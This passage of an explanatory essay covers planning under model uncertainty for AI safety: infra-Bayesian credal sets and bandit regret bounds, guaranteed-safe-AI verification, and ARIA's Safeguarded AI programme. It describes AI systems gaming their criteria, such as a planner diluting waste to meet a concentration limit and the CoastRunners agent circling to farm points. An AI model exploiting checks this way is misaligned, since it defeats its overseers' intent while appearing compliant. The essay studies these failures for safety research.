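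Only some planners change their minds this way. An investor who makes one decision has no later choice to make, and RAMBO finishes training its policy before anybody uses it. Robust Markov decision processes with rectangular sets avoid the problem, but the sets must be larger. Planners that keep updating a non-rectangular set and recalculating can still change their minds. The most serious objection to them is probably that they may refuse free information, since more data would shrink the set.

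The objection that the choice depends on how someone drew the set matters more for a planner than for Ellsberg's bettor. Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask what it could mean for a person's probabilities to be wrong if probabilities only describe that person's beliefs. A planner's models, however, can be wrong about the world. If a robot rolls off a loading dock, its designers learn that its models were wrong about the edge. They can compare the set with the model's actual errors, as Lu and colleagues did for penalties, but the comparison is hardest where nobody has collected data. The axioms for rational choice do not help there, because a set that includes the drop satisfies them as well as one that leaves it out.

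## Infra-Bayesianism: planning when the true world is outside the hypothesis class

Ellsberg's bettor knew that one of 61 possible urns was the real one. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem and Bengio's 2024 bounds similarly assume realizability, meaning that the true world is among the hypotheses considered. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a way to learn and plan without that assumption.

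### Confidence in the wrong coin

Suppose a coin lands tails 20% of the time and that tails means harm. A guardrail like Bengio's considers only two coins, one that lands tails 10% of the time and one that lands tails half the time. It starts by giving them equal probabilities.

After 500 tosses with 100 tails, the first coin is about $10^{32}$ times as probable as the second. The guardrail drops the second coin unless α is extremely small, so the highest risk among the theories it keeps is 10%, half the true risk. Before the first toss, the estimate would have been 50%, which was safe. The data made the estimate worse because the guardrail compares its theories only with each other.

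A much larger hypothesis class may not help. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on infra-Bayesianism, describes a learner that initially treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it estimates the chance of heads as $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but matches the average frequency of heads.

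But suppose the results come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After the block of 64 heads, the learner has seen 85 heads in 127 tosses and puts the chance of tails at 33%. Four standard deviations above that estimate is still only 50%. The next 128 tosses are all tails. At the end of every later block, the learner again favors the wrong outcome for the next one, with more confidence each time.

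### Why the truth is usually missing

The essay argues that a learner cannot use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the learner can do. The real world takes far more, since it contains the learner's own hardware and often other agents. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI alignment research podcast, Kosoy pointed out that an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself, because it could look up the prediction and do the opposite. Two agents usually cannot have perfect models of each other either. Kosoy says that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because all their hypotheses have low complexity.

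A reader of the essay objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose one function gives the size of a network's largest group of points in which every two are connected, and another gives the size of its largest group in which no two are. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but a learner that can ask for the answer on a network of its choice can tell which function it faces by asking about a single network in which every two points are connected.

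The reply was that such cases are contrived. Designers use learning because they know little about the world in advance, so the hypothesis class has to be very broad, and it is extremely implausible that such a class could be feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe. This seems right about the universe, but the reader's example also shows that a learner can use an easily checked property of something it could never compute, which is close to the idea behind infra-Bayesianism.

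### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Each of Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses is a credal set that fixes some regularities and leaves everything else open. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 contains every distribution that satisfies this condition, including those whose odd-numbered bits no computer could predict. A Bayesian would also have to choose a distribution for the odd-numbered bits, and could be wrong about them.

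The agent has a prior over these hypotheses and chooses the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_i\ \min_{P\in C_i}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[U]$$

where $w_i$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $i$, $C_i$ is its credal set and $U$ is the total reward. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the worst case over all the models it keeps, whereas Kosoy and Appel's agent averages over the hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one.

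Suppose the agent watches 200 bits appear one at a time and can bet $1 at even odds on each bit before it appears. It gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 and a 90% probability to a hypothesis that allows any sequence of bits.

| Policy | Worst case if even bits are 0 | Worst case if everything is open | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
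| Bet on 0 at even steps until the first loss | 100 | −1 | 9.1 |
| Bet on 0 at every even step | 100 | −100 | −80 |
| Second policy, plus a bet at every odd step | 0 | −101 | −90.9 |

The second policy is the best of the four. The agent tests the regularity because it can stop after losing $1, and it doesn't bet on the odd bits because, under both hypotheses, every bet on them could lose. If it put all the distributions into one set and planned for the worst case in that set, it would never bet.

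A hypothesis under which every policy has the same worst case does not affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to every policy's score. This removes much of the paralysis that affects Cohen and Hutter's agent. If the autopilot circling the closed airport gave a 5% probability to a hypothesis in which any unfamiliar airport is fatal, leaving would be worth about 0.95 and circling about 0.18, so it would leave. It would also accept a 5% risk of a crash, as an ordinary Bayesian would. Infra-Bayesianism therefore does not replace Cohen and Hutter's pessimism as protection against irreversible mistakes.

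The essay illustrates the advantage over Bayesian planning with a bookmaker called Omega. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of a "yes". It asks one of them, and the player can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with the answers, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per game on average.

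Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses the question. Every bet then has a negative worst case, so she refuses to play. She would also refuse if Omega chose by flipping a coin, and so miss a small profit. A prior that also contained the coin-flip hypothesis could lead her to try a few bets and stop if she lost. Bob could do the same, but only if he thought to include a hypothesis that linked Omega's choice to his bets.

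### An update rule that keeps to the plan

If the agent updated every distribution in a set by Bayes' rule, it could abandon its plans, like the bettor with the flexible ticket who planned to choose black and then switched to red.

Kosoy and Appel avoid this by keeping two more numbers for each distribution. The first is the probability the distribution assigned to what happened. The second is the agent's expected reward from everything that could have happened instead. For the ticket, the second number is the expected payment on yellow.

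| Black balls in the urn | Expected payment on yellow | Total if the bettor chooses red | Total if the bettor chooses black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 100 | 67 |
| 60 | 0 | 33 | 67 |

If there are no black balls, for example, choosing red has an expected value of 100, with 33 from the 1/3 chance of drawing red and 67 from yellow. In the worst case, red is worth 33 and black is worth 67, the same as before the announcement, so the bettor chooses black, as planned.

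Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection to sticking to plans still applies to Kosoy and Appel's rule, because the rule evaluates a policy by its value at the start. Unlike a program that carries out a policy fixed in advance, an agent using this rule can decide as it goes, but it must keep track of the extra numbers.

### What it means to learn a credal set

An agent's regret under a hypothesis is the best worst-case value any policy could achieve minus the worst-case value the agent's policy achieves. In the betting example, the second policy has no regret if the even bits are 0 and a regret of 1 if everything is open, however long the game lasts. Its regret per step therefore approaches zero under both hypotheses.

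A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single policy can achieve this for every hypothesis in the class without the agent knowing in advance which one is true. If the true world belongs to any of the credal sets, an agent following such a policy eventually earns, on average, at least what that set guarantees. It can earn more if the parts of the world that the set leaves open turn out to be favorable.

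Credal sets don't help where one early mistake is irreversible, so some classes are still not learnable.

### Kosoy's imprecise bandits

These definitions don't tell us how long learning takes. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves a bound for bandits, where nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the agent has learned. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. In each round an imaginary adversary picks any distribution in the chosen arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. Over $N$ rounds, the regret is

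$$N\,\max_x\ \min_{P\in H(x)}\ \mathbb{E}^{P}[r(x,y)]\ -\ \min\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(x_n,y_n)\Bigr]$$

where $H(x)$ is the credal set of arm $x$, $y$ is the outcome and $r$ is the reward. The second minimum is over everything the adversary could do within the sets.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The total number of leisure trips is steady, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights themselves. The roads to the beach and the cinema both cross a third road, which has steady traffic. In the worst case, all the leisure trips go through the crossing where leisure drivers wait longer, so the best fixed setting treats the two crossings alike, and the city can find it without predicting the split.

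Standard methods don't work here. Stochastic bandit methods assume that each arm's distribution never changes. Adversarial bandit methods allow arbitrary changes, but they need either a limited number of arms or rewards that vary smoothly across arms. Kosoy's bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, but it uses a weaker standard of comparison, since the agent only has to match the best guaranteed reward and not the best arm in hindsight.

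Her algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within it.

1. Start with every hypothesis in the class.
2. Find the remaining hypothesis whose best arm has the highest worst-case reward.
3. Play that arm until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
4. Discard the hypotheses that are too far from the average outcome, and return to step 2.

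If an arm does worse than the optimistic hypothesis guarantees, its results are evidence against that hypothesis. Kosoy proves that only a limited number of these cycles can involve substantial regret, because each one shrinks the set of remaining hypotheses by a fixed proportion. The approach suits problems where bad rounds are acceptable, since the algorithm seeks out arms that might be good.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on expected regret is

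$$R\,S^{-1}D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N}+D_Z^{2}\,C$$

Here $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of equations that each hypothesis imposes on an arm's average outcome, and $C$ is the range of the rewards. $S$ is small when an average outcome can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from every outcome the hypothesis allows. $R$ measures how unevenly the hypotheses' parameters affect their predictions. Kosoy's thesis, also called *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), shows that $R$ and $S$ are necessary.

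The main term of the regret bound grows as $\sqrt N$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves its average per round. Its other factors can be large. In another example, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. Two of the patient's three symptoms follow formulas with unknown constants, and the third is unpredictable. Kosoy gives $S=1$, $R\le 12$, $D_Z=10$ and $D_W=5$, so the main term is about $4{,}600\sqrt N$. If rewards range over 2 units, regret can't exceed $2N$, and the bound falls below that only after more than 400,000 years of monthly visits. The missing constants would probably lengthen this. The actual regret may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

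The theorem covers hypotheses that set linear equations on the average outcome, such as a fixed probability for an event, or for one event given another. The hypotheses must also fit into a finite-dimensional space, and the reward must be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too abruptly. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, but the theorem's bound grows with the square of the dimension, while the best known bound for them grows linearly. The theorem doesn't cover inequalities, and Kosoy found that simple examples in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor bounds.

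### What the credal sets still assume

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't eliminate it. The true world still has to be in at least one of the credal sets, and that set has to be informative enough to be useful. Suppose all of the warehouse robot's informative hypotheses include the rule that rolling forward never changes its height. The rule is false at the edge of the loading dock, so the only hypothesis containing the true world is the one that leaves everything open, and it guarantees nothing.

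A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees less. Suppose that each even bit is 0 with a probability of 95%. The hypothesis that all even bits are 0 fails after about 20 even steps on average, and the agent that stops at its first loss stops there. The hypothesis that each even bit is 0 with a probability of at least 90% remains true, but it guarantees only 80 cents per bet on average, while the bets earn 90 cents. It is also an inequality, which Kosoy's theorem does not cover.

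Computation is another obstacle, which Kosoy's analysis ignores. She wrote later in *linear infra bayesian bandits* that the problem still had no computationally efficient algorithm, probably because nobody had got around to finding one. Her bound also doesn't cover actions that change later situations, and those actions matter most to a planner. She cites a 2021 result that does cover them, but it requires a finite number of actions and its regret grows faster, as $N^{2/3}$.

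Some critics object to worst-case planning itself, as critics of the maximin rule did in the debate over Ellsberg's urn. They argue that a person who planned for the worst would spend the day preparing for a stroke. Defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. If one of its hypotheses puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the evidence fits that hypothesis, the agent will learn to plan using that limit.

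This answers the objection that worst-case planning is pessimistic about everything, but only for regularities that some hypothesis describes. If the odd bits were 1s 70% of the time, the agent in the betting example would never bet on them, however many it saw, because neither of its hypotheses describes them. So the agent is cautious about everything its designers left out, whether or not those things could be learned.

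### Other responses to an incomplete class

A simpler response is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else is true", with a small prior probability. Applying Bayes' rule then requires the probability of each observation given that something else is true. One option is to treat all sequences as equally likely. For coin tosses, this makes the same predictions as the coin that lands tails half the time, which came out $10^{32}$ times less likely than the other wrong coin.

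The catch-all also needs a prediction about harm. If it predicts certain harm from every action, a guardrail that uses the highest risk any hypothesis predicts will block everything while it keeps the catch-all. If the catch-all has a probability of 1%, a guardrail that averages risk across hypotheses adds only about one percentage point to each action's risk. The hypothesis that left every bit open was also a catch-all, but it didn't need a probability for each observation, and it discouraged only bets that could lose.

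Another response is to check whether even the best hypothesis fits the data, and to stop if it doesn't. This works well for the two coins. If the coin lands tails 10% of the time, the chance of 20 or more tails in 100 tosses is about 1 in 500, so a check could detect the poor fit long before toss 500.

The check helps only if it looks for the right thing and stopping is safe. With the doubling blocks, counting tails reveals nothing because the learner allows any bias, but a test for long runs would catch the problem at once. No check helps the robot on the concrete floor before it reaches the edge, because every step recorded until then fits the rule about its height.

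Credal sets can also come from data. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner with several training sets, each possibly from a different source, such as a different hospital. In one version, the learner fits a distribution to each training set and allows a fraction ε of the probability to go anywhere. The credal set contains all the resulting distributions and their mixtures. If ε is 5%, an outcome that none of the hospitals recorded can have a probability of up to 5%, whereas every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around the recorded data's distribution would give it zero probability.

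They prove limits on a trained model's error on data from a new source. Some of their results don't assume realizability, but in their field the word means that some available model makes no errors. All the results still assume that the new source's distribution is in the credal set. The results concern prediction and don't cover how a planner's actions might change the data.

One of their examples shows how that assumption can fail. The first training set contains the numbers 4, 5 and 6 three times each, and the second contains 5 six times and 6 twice. Their method sets each number's minimum probability to its lowest nonzero frequency across the training sets, which is 1/3 for 4. The second set has no 4s, so a distribution that matched it would be outside the credal set, and the limits wouldn't apply to new data from that source.

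## Guaranteed safe AI: errors in the world model and gaps in the safety specification

Caprio and colleagues assume that their credal set contains the distribution that new data will come from. Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants have to defend such assumptions to a regulator. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of AI systems for dangerous settings do the same, using an approach with three components.

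1. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. It can be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models.
2. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes count as unacceptable. Ideally, it reflects a public decision about how much risk to accept.
3. The verifier checks whether the AI system satisfies the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation.

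The planning AI can remain a black box because the guarantee concerns what it does, not how it works. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, which a few hundred lines of human-written code can do. An untrusted AI could therefore search for the proof, but people would still have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

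Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to handle Knightian uncertainty, where no probabilities are justified. Their main example is human behavior. A model of people that was both accurate and easy to inspect would probably have to be a generally intelligent AI. They suggest instead modeling each person as a set of possible behaviors and requiring the verifier to check that the specification holds for every behavior in the set.

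Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant where an operator has to respond to alarms. The model might state only that the operator takes between 1 and 30 minutes. The verifier must then show that

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Pr\nolimits_{P}^{\pi}(\text{violation})\ \le\ \delta$$

where $\pi$ is the plan, $\mathcal{P}$ contains a model for each possible response, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk. Bengio's 2024 guardrail applied the same worst-case test to its theories.

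The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate these effects. A model over-approximates a system if it allows everything the system can do, and possibly more. If a valve lets through 8 to 9 liters per second, a model that allows anything from 5 to 12 is an over-approximation. A plan that is safe for every flow in the wider range is safe for the real valve, even if nobody knows the exact flow. The disadvantage is conservatism, which adds up across components as it did for the ten workshops.

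### One plan blocked, one plan approved

The plant's AI proposes raising a reactor's temperature from 150°C to 180°C to increase output. The specification allows at most a 0.01% chance per year that the pressure exceeds the reactor's limit. All the plant's records come from temperatures below 160°C, and two models fit them equally well.

| Model | Yearly chance of excess pressure at 150°C | At 180°C |
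|---|---|---|
| A: one reaction | 0.001% | 0.004% |
| B: a second reaction starts near 170°C and releases gas | 0.001% | 30% |

Model B is correct. A verifier that uses only model A approves the plan, while one that uses both models finds a worst case of 30% and rejects it. Checking the worst case helps here only because the set includes a model with the correct chemistry.

An over-approximate model could also block the plan without identifying the second reaction. It could allow the reactor to release any amount of energy, up to the total stored in its contents, at temperatures above the recorded range. But this would also block harmless plans at 165°C until someone ran a careful test.

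The AI then proposes a cheaper catalyst, which produces 40 kilograms a day of a pollutant that flows into a river with the wastewater. Both models predict this correctly. The specification covers pressure, temperature and a list of dangerous gases, but not the pollutant. The chance of a violation is 0.001% under both models, so the verifier approves the plan.

Adding models cannot solve this problem. If the pollutant does not affect anything on the specification's list, every model gives the polluting plan the same chance of a violation as an otherwise identical plan with a filter that removes the pollutant. The highest chance over any set of models is also the same for both, so a set that blocks the polluting plan blocks the filtered one as well. The filter costs money, so a planner that maximizes profit chooses to pollute whenever the verifier approves both.

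A model in which the pollutant corrodes the gas pipes would distinguish the plans. But it would block pollution only because of the damage to the pipes, so a planner could install better pipes and still pollute.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations contradict the world model. A monitor might detect pressure rising faster than predicted, perhaps in time to cool the reactor. With the new catalyst, every prediction comes true, so the monitor has nothing to detect.

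### Variables the model lacks

Suppose the plant's managers now add a rule against killing fish, but the world model ends at the waste pipe and contains no river. The verifier cannot evaluate the rule. If a programmer makes the verifier assume that no fish die outside the model, every plan passes the rule.

This kind of gap is easy to create with learned models. Wang and colleagues note that a model can contain everything needed to predict rewards and still leave out a fact needed to distinguish safe from unsafe actions. Some systems are designed to learn only what helps with their task, so training a model to maximize the plant's output would not encourage it to represent fish.

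More world models would help here, but only if they include the river. The most cautious over-approximation would include the possibility that the fish die under any plan, so the verifier would reject every plan, even shutting the plant down. A more useful one would include that possibility only when something other than clean water leaves the pipe. The verifier would then approve the filtered plan and reject the polluting one, even though nobody knows how toxic the pollutant is.

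### Proxies that the planner can move

Managers who can't model fish may choose something easier to measure, such as a limit of 5 milligrams of pollutant per liter of waste water. The plant releases 40 kilograms of pollutant a day in 4 million liters of water, which is 10 milligrams per liter, so the plan would fail. But the AI can pump another 6 million liters of river water through the pipe, which lowers the concentration to 4 milligrams per liter without reducing the amount of pollutant that enters the river.

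Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Concentration is a reasonable sign of pollution as long as nobody is looking for an easy way to lower it. The planner could also tamper with the sensor, but dilution requires no deception, and every model predicts its effects correctly.

AI systems exploit criteria in practice too. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to score points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards them for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon without ever finishing the race, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players on average. The score was a reasonable sign of good racing only when players were trying to win.

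### Planning against the worst reading

A designer who is unsure what people want could apply the maximin rule to specifications as well as models. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a set of specifications or a distribution over them. Write $\Phi$ for a set of readings of what people want. The planner would then look for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\varphi\in\Phi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Pr\nolimits_{P}^{\pi}(\varphi\ \text{holds})$$

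where $\varphi$ is one reading. If $\Phi$ contains the reading that people actually intend and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true world, a plan's score is at most the true probability that it does what they intend.

In the table, the first reading of "do not pollute" limits the concentration to 5 milligrams per liter, and the second limits the total entering the river to 10 kilograms a day.

| Plan | Daily profit | Concentration in waste water | Pollutant entering the river |
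|---|---|---|---|
| Release the pollutant | $100,000 | 10 mg per liter | 40 kg |
| Dilute and release it | $98,000 | 4 mg per liter | 40 kg |
| Burn it in the open | $90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter it out and store it safely | $80,000 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first reading, the most profitable plan that passes is dilution. Requiring a plan to satisfy both readings blocks dilution, because the second covers what the first misses. Using several readings therefore helps even when nobody knows which one is right.

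But both readings are about the river, so neither distinguishes filtering the waste from burning it, which sends toxic smoke over the town. As with models, if two plans differ only in something that no reading mentions, they get the same score under every reading, and the planner chooses the more profitable one. Adding more readings would not prevent the smoke if all of them left out the air.

Maximin over readings can also rule out every plan. Suppose the plant makes the chlorine the town uses to disinfect its drinking water, and one reading counts interrupting the supply as harm. If the filter breaks, running the plant violates the limit on pollution and stopping it violates the other reading. The planner could choose the plan with the smallest violation, but someone would first have to decide how many kilograms of pollutant are as bad as a day without clean water.

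Errors in a specification are also harder to discover than errors in a model. A test at 170°C can refute model A, but no measurement of the plant can show what people meant by "pollution". Learning specifications from human choices does not fully solve this, because even unlimited data of most kinds fits several reward functions equally well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. This would alert the managers to the dilution plan but not to the smoke, because the two readings agree about the smoke.

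### The next-best plan

Each new rule in the table removed the planner's first choice, and the planner moved to the most profitable plan left. A weak planner that had considered only releasing the pollutant or filtering it would have switched to filtering, which is safe, after the first rule. A stronger planner also finds dilution and burning, so the same rule only moves it to another unsafe plan.

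The risk grows with the number of plans the planner can find. Suppose there are ten harmful plans more profitable than the filter, and the rules catch each one independently with 99% probability. The chance that at least one gets through is about 10%, and with 500 such plans it is over 99%. As with the optimizer's curse, the search tends to select the plans on which the check is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, partly so that it has no reason to keep optimizing for them. This removes the pressure that comes from the specification, but the pressure in the plant comes from profit, and it continues as long as a more profitable plan passes the check.

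A rule that lists what is allowed leaves fewer loopholes than one that lists what is forbidden. The specification could prohibit everything from leaving the plant except the product, clean water and ordinary air. That would rule out dumping waste in the river, releasing smoke and burying waste in the ground. Engineers can also check it by weighing what goes in and what comes out, without thinking of each pollutant in advance. It would also forbid some harmless releases, such as clean sand, and it would not protect workers from fumes inside the building. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such conservative specifications as sufficient for safety but not necessary, which makes them the counterpart of an ambiguity set with a large radius.

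### Whether adequate models can be built

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the obvious objection that the world is too complicated and chaotic for anyone to model accurately enough.

First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This is sound, but the guarantee may become too weak to justify approving anything useful.

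Second, they argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a plan can succeed with accurate predictions of only the things it depends on, whereas a safety proof has to cover every relevant side effect. For example, the plant's AI can make a profit without knowing anything about fish. Also, an AI's ability to predict something does not give its developers a model they can inspect.

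Third, every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is probably the strongest reply. It supports writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that a proof built on them is worth producing.

The difficulty varies greatly between applications. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples range from DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens to an AI that stabilizes the climate. The synthesizer example needs a list of prohibited sequences and a model of one machine, while the climate example needs a model of the climate and the ecosystems that depend on it.

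Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, observes that existing methods for verifying agents as they learn either assume an accurate model or known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. He suggests treating verification as an ongoing comparison of the model with the world. One starting point is safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it is better than the old one under every plausible model. So far this method works mainly on small problems with a lot of recorded data.

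His example is a delivery robot that has learned to navigate a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe and quick, but the records don't include the forklifts that drive there. The verifier would have to mark the shortcut as uncertified based on the missing data, because the prediction itself doesn't indicate any danger.

### What a proof about a model is worth

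A proof about a model supports a claim about the world only to the extent that the model is right. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. For a plant that takes one step an hour, this bound is only 49% over 30 days if $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, and 99.3% if $\epsilon$ is 0.001%.

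Even these figures may be too high, because $\epsilon$ has to hold for the plan that the AI's search selects, not just for past operations.

A world model written as computer code can pass a check and still have wrong rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had language models write simulators from stated rules. They accepted a program if it ran on test inputs without breaking declared conditions. On three small worlds with known rules, the accepted programs were exactly right in all 24 simulations of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step directly got none of the 24 fully right. But when a much weaker language model wrote the programs, the check accepted every one, although none had all the rules right.

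That check is weaker than a proof, but a proof would have the same limitation if the conditions it established left out some of the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues say that when the program is correct, the remaining errors are in the specification and in the step that turns observations into the program's variables. For example, if a faulty gauge reports 5 bar when the reactor is at 11, the program will use the wrong pressure even if its model of the chemistry is correct.

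Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even complete knowledge of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. They propose extending verification down to the sensors and chips and making hardware tampering detectable. This closes the known gap, but attackers could still exploit another physical effect that nobody modeled.

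### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through a £59 million programme, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan had three parts: a language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to help experts build the models and to train verifiable AI systems; and real-world applications. ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

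The programme has since changed direction, for two reasons given in Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. AI capabilities advanced faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the machine learning part and moved its £18 million into tools that general AI systems could use. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

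ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to offering powerful AI through a general chat interface. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser.

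Projects from the first round continue to their scheduled end. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed some of the theoretical projects as closed, including Kosoy's, and others as active. It also listed cybersecurity funding as still open to applications. The theorists' task is to define languages in which people and AI systems can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of systems. Ammann's thesis describes the finished toolkit as a goal, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

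Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's code already provides much of the world model, and some requirements are easy to state exactly. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make proofs easier to produce, but it would be weaker evidence that the approach works for a chemical plant, where the model of the chemistry and the list of harms are both incomplete.

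Ammann also acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how to include the people affected when deciding which risks are acceptable. For the plant, that would mean asking the townspeople as well as the managers, since the townspeople would breathe the smoke and are the most likely to notice that no rule covers air pollution.
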